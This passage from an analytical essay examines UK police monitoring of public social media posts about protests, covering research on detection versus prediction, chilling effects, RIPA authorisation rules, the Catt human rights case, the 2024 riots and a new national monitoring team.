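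Most of these were reports of things already happening. Burnap told Gizmodo that the "prediction element" was detecting an event before anyone had reported it, and Alsaedi and colleagues accept that their results do not necessarily make it possible to "predict a riot". A few tweets were about future events. At 1.19pm someone tweeted a rumour that a riot in Enfield would start at four. Police recorded a similar warning 56 minutes later, and by 3.37pm people were tweeting about looting in Enfield. Judging how useful such rumours are would also require counting those that named places where nothing happened, and the researchers left the detection of false rumours to future work.

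Other research makes a similar distinction between detection and forecasting. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future*, a 2017 literature review, notes that crises and political uprisings do not occur regularly, and that the task is usually to detect them in real time. *Event Detection in Twitter* (2021) adds that social and political factors can help make an event disruptive, whereas most systems rely on the text and timing of posts.

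Forecasting has had some success where unrest is frequent. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), which tests a system for forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia, reports that earlier systems warned of unrest in Latin America before news coverage did. One of them, EMBERS, used social media, blogs and online newspapers to produce alerts that specified who would act, where, when and how. Such an alert could help police decide how many officers to send, but it would not identify which of several thousand marchers intended to hurt someone. The danger of treating harmless people as threats is greatest when police try to pick out those individuals.

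People outside the police can also use monitoring to challenge the police view of a protest. Williams, Edwards and colleagues (2013), in *Policing cyber-neighbourhoods*, described a "tension engine" for COSMOS, the program the Dencik team later used in its own exercise. The engine detects unusual levels of tension in posts and lets users compare them with statistics on crime and deprivation. Its developers thought people could use it to question official accounts of unrest, though anyone outside the police would need access to the data.

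### The 2020 revision

Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré (2020), in *From pre-emption to slowness*, returned to the research on the NDEDIU and added a second case, Avon and Somerset Police. The force began piloting Qlik Sense, a data analysis program, in 2016. It came to use the program for more than 30 applications, including assessing the risk from known offenders and measuring staff performance.

The new article distinguishes pre-emption from deterrence more sharply. Deterrence depends on people imagining the punishment and changing their behaviour. Pre-emption assumes that some people will not be deterred, so police act on a forecast, and the target may know nothing about it until officers arrive. More data will always suggest more possible harms, which leads to what the article calls "ceaseless intervention". Police may also lose interest in why people are angry, since they can respond to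 signs of anger without knowing the cause.

This account fits drone strikes, one of the article's examples, better than it fits Officer D's visits, because police who visit a man to talk him out of causing trouble must think he can be persuaded.

The more important revision concerns professional judgement, which the researchers treated in 2017 mainly as a way for bias to enter the process. Andrejevic and colleagues also see it as a source of friction, because an officer who stops to think delays the move from forecast to action. They value this delay, since political argument and deliberation also need time.

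Dencik, Hintz and Carey doubt that human oversight is a reliable safeguard. Frontline staff in Avon and Somerset who went against the model had to record and explain their decision, and managers traced gaps in the data to individual officers. These rules make it easier to agree with the model, and an officer who overrides it risks being blamed if something goes wrong. The article concludes that keeping a "human in the loop" can serve mainly to make the system look legitimate. It also warns that officers who work with a model for long enough may lose the experience they need to challenge it.

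These are better grounds for doubting professional judgement than the 2017 article offered, but they come from a local force's general use of data. Neither article reports that NDEDIU officers had to justify ignoring a flagged post about a protest.

Andrejevic and colleagues also point out that police can rarely show that a crime was both accurately predicted and prevented. If officers visit a man before a march and he stays at home, they cannot tell whether they stopped him from doing harm or bothered someone harmless. They could learn more by recording how many people carried out their threats when police took no action on their flagged posts.

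## Freedom to protest and the rules on watching public posts

In the last step of their argument, Dencik, Hintz and Carey expect dissent to be limited if police find more people and posts threatening, although their conclusion only mentions an "increasingly complex terrain". Monitoring could limit dissent directly, when officers visit or arrest someone before a march. It could also do so indirectly, through what lawyers call a chilling effect, if people stay at home or keep quiet because they think police are reading their posts.

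The researchers measured neither and interviewed no protesters. A chilling effect also requires people to know or suspect that police are watching. Monitoring that nobody notices cannot deter anyone beforehand, though it can still lead to an unjustified police visit.

### Whether surveillance deters people

Some of the best evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about secret surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the disclosures began. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the comparison, even though the pages were lawful and people could read them alone at home. The result suggests that publicity about surveillance can change behaviour, but reading an encyclopedia is very different from joining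 a march.

Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) deals more directly with political speech. She reminded some of her 255 American participants that the government might be monitoring them, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about air strikes. The reminder made those who considered surveillance justified less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them, but had little effect on those who considered it unjustified. If that holds for protest, committed campaigners may be harder to deter than people who broadly trust the police and are thinking of going to their first march.

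British evidence is more limited. In a survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel's 2019 report on live facial recognition, more than a third of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used it. The survey recorded intentions, not behaviour, and people may well find facial recognition cameras more intimidating than officers reading tweets. Dencik and Jonathan Cable interviewed British activists and held focus groups with members of the public for *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017). They found that people were uneasy about surveillance but also resigned to it, and were coming to accept it as a normal part of life.

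None of this research measures whether police monitoring of public posts reduces attendance at British protests. Marches over the war in Gaza drew hundreds of thousands of people to London from October 2023, so monitoring has not ended mass protest. But we cannot tell from those crowds who stayed away. Someone with an insecure immigration status has more to lose from a police record than most marchers do. It is reasonable to believe that monitoring deters some people, though nobody knows how many.

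### When a public post is private

Officer D told Dencik and colleagues that a few years earlier police would have treated any comment made in the open as available to everybody. By 2015, he thought that even for public posts "we still need authority because it's surveillance", a change he called "quite a turnaround for the police".

The first of two reasons for the change is what people intend when they post. Dencik and colleagues argue that people post to tell friends about a protest or share a photograph for a campaign, and that police use the posts for a purpose those people did not intend. This argument is persuasive for a remark to a few friends on an open page, but weaker for a tweet with a march's hashtag, because the person who wrote it probably wants as many strangers as possible to see it.

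The second reason, which covers both cases, is that police can learn more from posts together than from each one alone. One tweet may show only that a woman opposes an arms fair. If an officer compiles a year of her public tweets, they could show where she works, who she travels with and when she is away from home, information that nobody had put together before.

The Home Office's *Covert surveillance and property interference code of practice*, last updated in February 2024, compares public areas of the internet to a public street. Two people talking on a bus can reasonably expect that no official is recording them, even though other passengers can hear. People who post to a wide audience have a weaker claim to privacy, but they do not lose it just because they left their privacy settings open. The claim is stronger when officials collect several records to establish a pattern of behaviour.

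### Surveillance law in 2015 and now

The main law in 2015 was the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Parliament had passed it before Facebook or Twitter existed, and Officer C said police had to work out what "the spirit of the law" intended. They decided that they needed authorisation to view someone's profile repeatedly or to keep the data for longer periods. When Dencik and colleagues asked for the exact limits, police said only "more than a couple of times" for viewing and "more than days" for retention.

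According to a note in the 2017 article, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 had since replaced much of this legislation. The Act did replace much of the law on intercepting messages and obtaining communications data, but it left in place Part II of the 2000 Act, which was still in force in August 2026. Part II governs directed surveillance, which is planned covert monitoring likely to obtain private information about a person.

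Under section 28, a designated official, normally a superintendent in a police force, may authorise directed surveillance only if they believe it is necessary and proportionate. The permitted grounds include preventing disorder as well as preventing or detecting crime, so police need not suspect the person of an offence. Police need a judge's approval before bugging someone's home, but not before watching their social media profile.

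Surrey Police and Sussex Police share a set of instructions that show how this works locally. Their *Internet Intelligence and Investigation Policy* (2024) classes the persistent monitoring of an open personal profile as directed surveillance if the person would not realise it was happening. The same applies to persistent monitoring of groups in connection with a protest, if officers seek or obtain personal information. Combined with the Home Office code, the policy would produce roughly these results for a march in Brighton:

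| What an officer does | Is authorisation needed? |
|---|---|
| Searches for the name of the march | Not normally |
| Checks a public channel to estimate attendance | No |
| Looks briefly at a profile to see whether it is relevant | Probably not |
| Records details from that profile to build a picture of the person's life | Possibly, even after one visit |
| Searches for a named protest group | Possibly |
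| Keeps checking one person's open profile without their knowledge | Yes |
| Watches accounts during sudden disorder, with no time to apply | No |

The "possibly" entries matter because the code often tells officials only to *consider* authorisation. Surrey and Sussex staff can ask a specialist compliance unit for advice. The forces warn them against assuming that a first look at a profile is always exempt, and suggest seeing the Act as "a tool to provide protection to the practitioner". That is a sensible way to persuade busy officers to seek authorisation, but Parliament also meant authorisation to protect the people they watch.

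Monitoring counts as covert only if police have not taken reasonable steps to tell people about it, so in principle a force could read posts openly through an account with a police badge. But Surrey and Sussex police found that Facebook's owner and other major platforms quickly suspended such accounts. Their officers now use covert profiles even for some work the forces call "overt", such as saving a video of an assault. They may capture the material but must not keep watching the account. This restriction matters because the account's owner cannot know that the visitor was a police officer.

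These rules cover only part of the practice that Dencik, Hintz and Carey described. Police may need authorisation when they focus on a person or group, but most of the monitoring in the study began with the name of an event and a list of threat words. Officers can usually search that way without permission, even with automated tools. This is defensible because a keyword search intrudes only slightly on each person whose post it scans. But the keywords help determine whom officers look at more closely, and no senior officer has to justify the choice of keywords at that stage.

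### What the researchers recommended

In their 2015 project report, Dencik and colleagues called for clearer definitions of "domestic extremism" and of public data, clearer terms for authorising surveillance, and more coherent oversight. They wanted police to understand the algorithms they used and to disclose what they collected, how long they kept it, and what led them to list a person or group in a database as a potential threat.

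Police and ministers have partly met the requests about authorisation and oversight. The code now has a section on online activity with worked examples, and a single Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the use of these powers. They have made much less progress on disclosure. Surrey and Sussex published their policy with several passages on covert work removed, and in 2025 the inspectorate was still asking forces to identify the tools they used.

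The researchers went too far in proposing that the definition of public data should include informed consent to uses the writer did not originally intend. A man who plans to take a knife to a march will not consent to police reading his posts. Taken literally, the rule would even stop officers from counting the people who say on a public page that they are coming. Limits on following individuals and keeping their data would deal with the more serious intrusions and still allow such counts.

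A police force that described its monitoring in detail might also deter more people than one that kept quiet, since Penney's readers changed their behaviour after they learned about surveillance. Secrecy is still worse, because it prevents anyone from challenging an abuse. A force could reduce this effect by publishing the limits on its monitoring along with the fact that it takes place.

### The case of John Catt

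The courts considered police retention of personal data in the case of John Catt, an 85-year-old peace campaigner. Dencik, Hintz and Carey mention in their article that he was classified as a domestic extremist. Catt often attended demonstrations by Smash EDO, a group that campaigned against an arms components factory in Brighton. Some of the group's supporters committed crimes. Police arrested Catt twice for obstructing the highway, but he had no convictions.

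In 2010 he asked police what information they held about him. They disclosed 66 entries from 2005 to 2009, most about Smash EDO protests and some about unrelated events, including a demonstration at a trade union conference. Officers had noted that he liked to sketch the scene. Police refused to delete the entries, and he took them to court.

Catt lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal and lost again in the Supreme Court in March 2015, by four judges to one. The majority accepted that keeping the records interfered with his private life but thought the intrusion minor and justified. The officers in the Cardiff study gave their interviews a few months later. To their credit, they described limits on keeping public posts even though the Supreme Court had just let police keep years of notes on Catt, who sketched at demonstrations.

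In January 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the United Kingdom had violated Catt's right to respect for his private life. The judges accepted that police might have had good reason to collect the information, but objected to police keeping it, because they had set no maximum period and had not given enough weight to the special protection due to data about political opinions. The judges also criticised the vagueness of "domestic extremism" as a basis for the database.

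Officers had seen Catt in person at public events, so the case did not concern social media. But the court's reasoning about retention would be hard to confine to paper notes, since a saved post about a march can reveal political opinions just as clearly. The judgment gives more support to limits on storing such information than to a ban on looking at it.

The judges also said that keeping the data must have had a "chilling effect". They inferred this from the circumstances, without evidence that anyone had stopped protesting. A court can reasonably do that when it decides whether the state has justified an intrusion, but the inference does not show how often deterrence occurs, which research has yet to establish.

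### The case for monitoring

David Omand, a former director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, set out the argument for social media intelligence with Jamie Bartlett and Carl Miller of the think tank Demos in *Introducing Social Media Intelligence* (2012). They thought it could help police follow fast-moving events, understand groups and detect criminal intent. They considered it legitimate only if police had sufficient cause, proportionate and necessary methods, proper authority with outside oversight, and a reasonable prospect of learning something useful. They also distinguished open, non-intrusive research that does not identify individuals from surveillance of particular people, which they said needs stronger controls.

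Protesters can also benefit when police read public posts. Police have a duty to protect a lawful march from people who want to attack it, and meeting that duty may require reading those people's posts. An accurate estimate of attendance can also spare a peaceful group an unnecessarily heavy police presence. If police stopped reading public posts, they might rely more on informants and undercover officers, who can intrude far more on people's lives.

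The riots of summer 2024 made the argument more urgent. After the Southport murders, false claims that the killer was an asylum seeker spread online. Crowds attacked a mosque in the town, and later hotels that housed asylum seekers. In its first review, published that December, the inspectorate concluded that the risk of disorder had been greater than police believed. In its second, in May 2025, it found that police had not kept pace with online communication. The Independent reported in *Elite police unit to monitor social media for anti-migrant posts* that the inspectorate and the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee had both called for a nationally coordinated capability to monitor social media.

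These reviews are the strongest evidence for monitoring, because the people at risk included families who could not simply leave their accommodation. But they support some kinds of monitoring more than others. The inspectorate found no compelling evidence that any one group had planned the riots in advance, and many of those arrested lived locally, so a database of known activists would have been of limited use. Searches for places and events would have been more likely to find the rioters' posts, although they also collect far more posts by harmless people.

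Police can also use social media to investigate offences that have already happened, which involves much less guesswork. For example, if a post itself incites violence, police can act without predicting what its author will do. In August 2024 regional organised crime units were pursuing hundreds of leads from online content, according to Jacques's *Online offenders inciting violent disorder pursued by ROCUs* (2024). A senior investigator was to assess whether the material met the criminal threshold before police identified and arrested anyone.

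### A new national team

In 2020 police chiefs moved responsibility for protest intelligence from counter-terrorism policing to the National Police Coordination Centre (NPoCC). Inspectors had recommended separating public order from extremism after the 2011 riots, and the move brought the work closer to that. A protester's post would now go to a body that deals with crowds and staffing, which seems a better place for it than a counter-terrorism unit.

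In July 2025, as protests outside asylum hotels spread, the policing minister, Diana Johnson, told MPs that a new National Internet Intelligence Investigations team would work from the NPoCC. Its officers, drawn from forces across England and Wales, would monitor social media and advise local commanders. The Independent reported that the initial funding ran only until 2026 and that later support would depend on spending priorities.

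By August 2026 the team had referred 106 posts to local forces, 50 of them in June, after protests in Southampton over the handling of a student's murder. The Free Speech Union's *Elite police squad reports over 100 social media posts to local forces* (2026) attributes these figures to freedom of information requests and refers readers to The Telegraph. The Free Speech Union campaigns against the policing of online speech and has supported people prosecuted over posts after Southport. Its account does not show how many posts the team read, how many of the 106 were criminal, or whether local officers visited anyone.

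Dencik, Hintz and Carey wrote that monitoring was "likely to expand" if police came to interpret risks as possible threats. The new team partly supports this prediction. Its remit covers "protest-related activity" in general, and the NPoCC describes its purpose as building a picture of "emerging, potential risks", which is close to the language of pre-emption. Nearly half of the team's referrals came in one month of protest.

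The evidence that the amount of monitoring has grown is weaker. The domestic extremism unit already had 17 people working on social media more than a decade earlier, and police wrote 2,500 intelligence reports from tweets about the London Olympics alone. Referrals to local forces are not directly comparable with intelligence reports, but 106 is a small number. The immediate reason for the new team was an outbreak of violence that police had underestimated. The researchers' theory about uncertainty may help explain the team's broad remit, but it isn't needed to explain why ministers wanted a team.

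The politics have changed more clearly. In 2015 the critics at the researchers' workshop were groups such as Netpol and Privacy International, and much of the concern was about the monitoring of environmentalists, peace campaigners and the left. Human rights groups still object to official monitoring, as Smith did over the records of people who criticised Prevent, but the Free Speech Union and senior Conservatives now object too. In 2025 Chris Philp, the shadow home secretary, accused the government of trying "to police what you post". He had been policing minister until 2024, and the social media team that Dencik and colleagues studied had developed while another Conservative, Theresa May, was home secretary.
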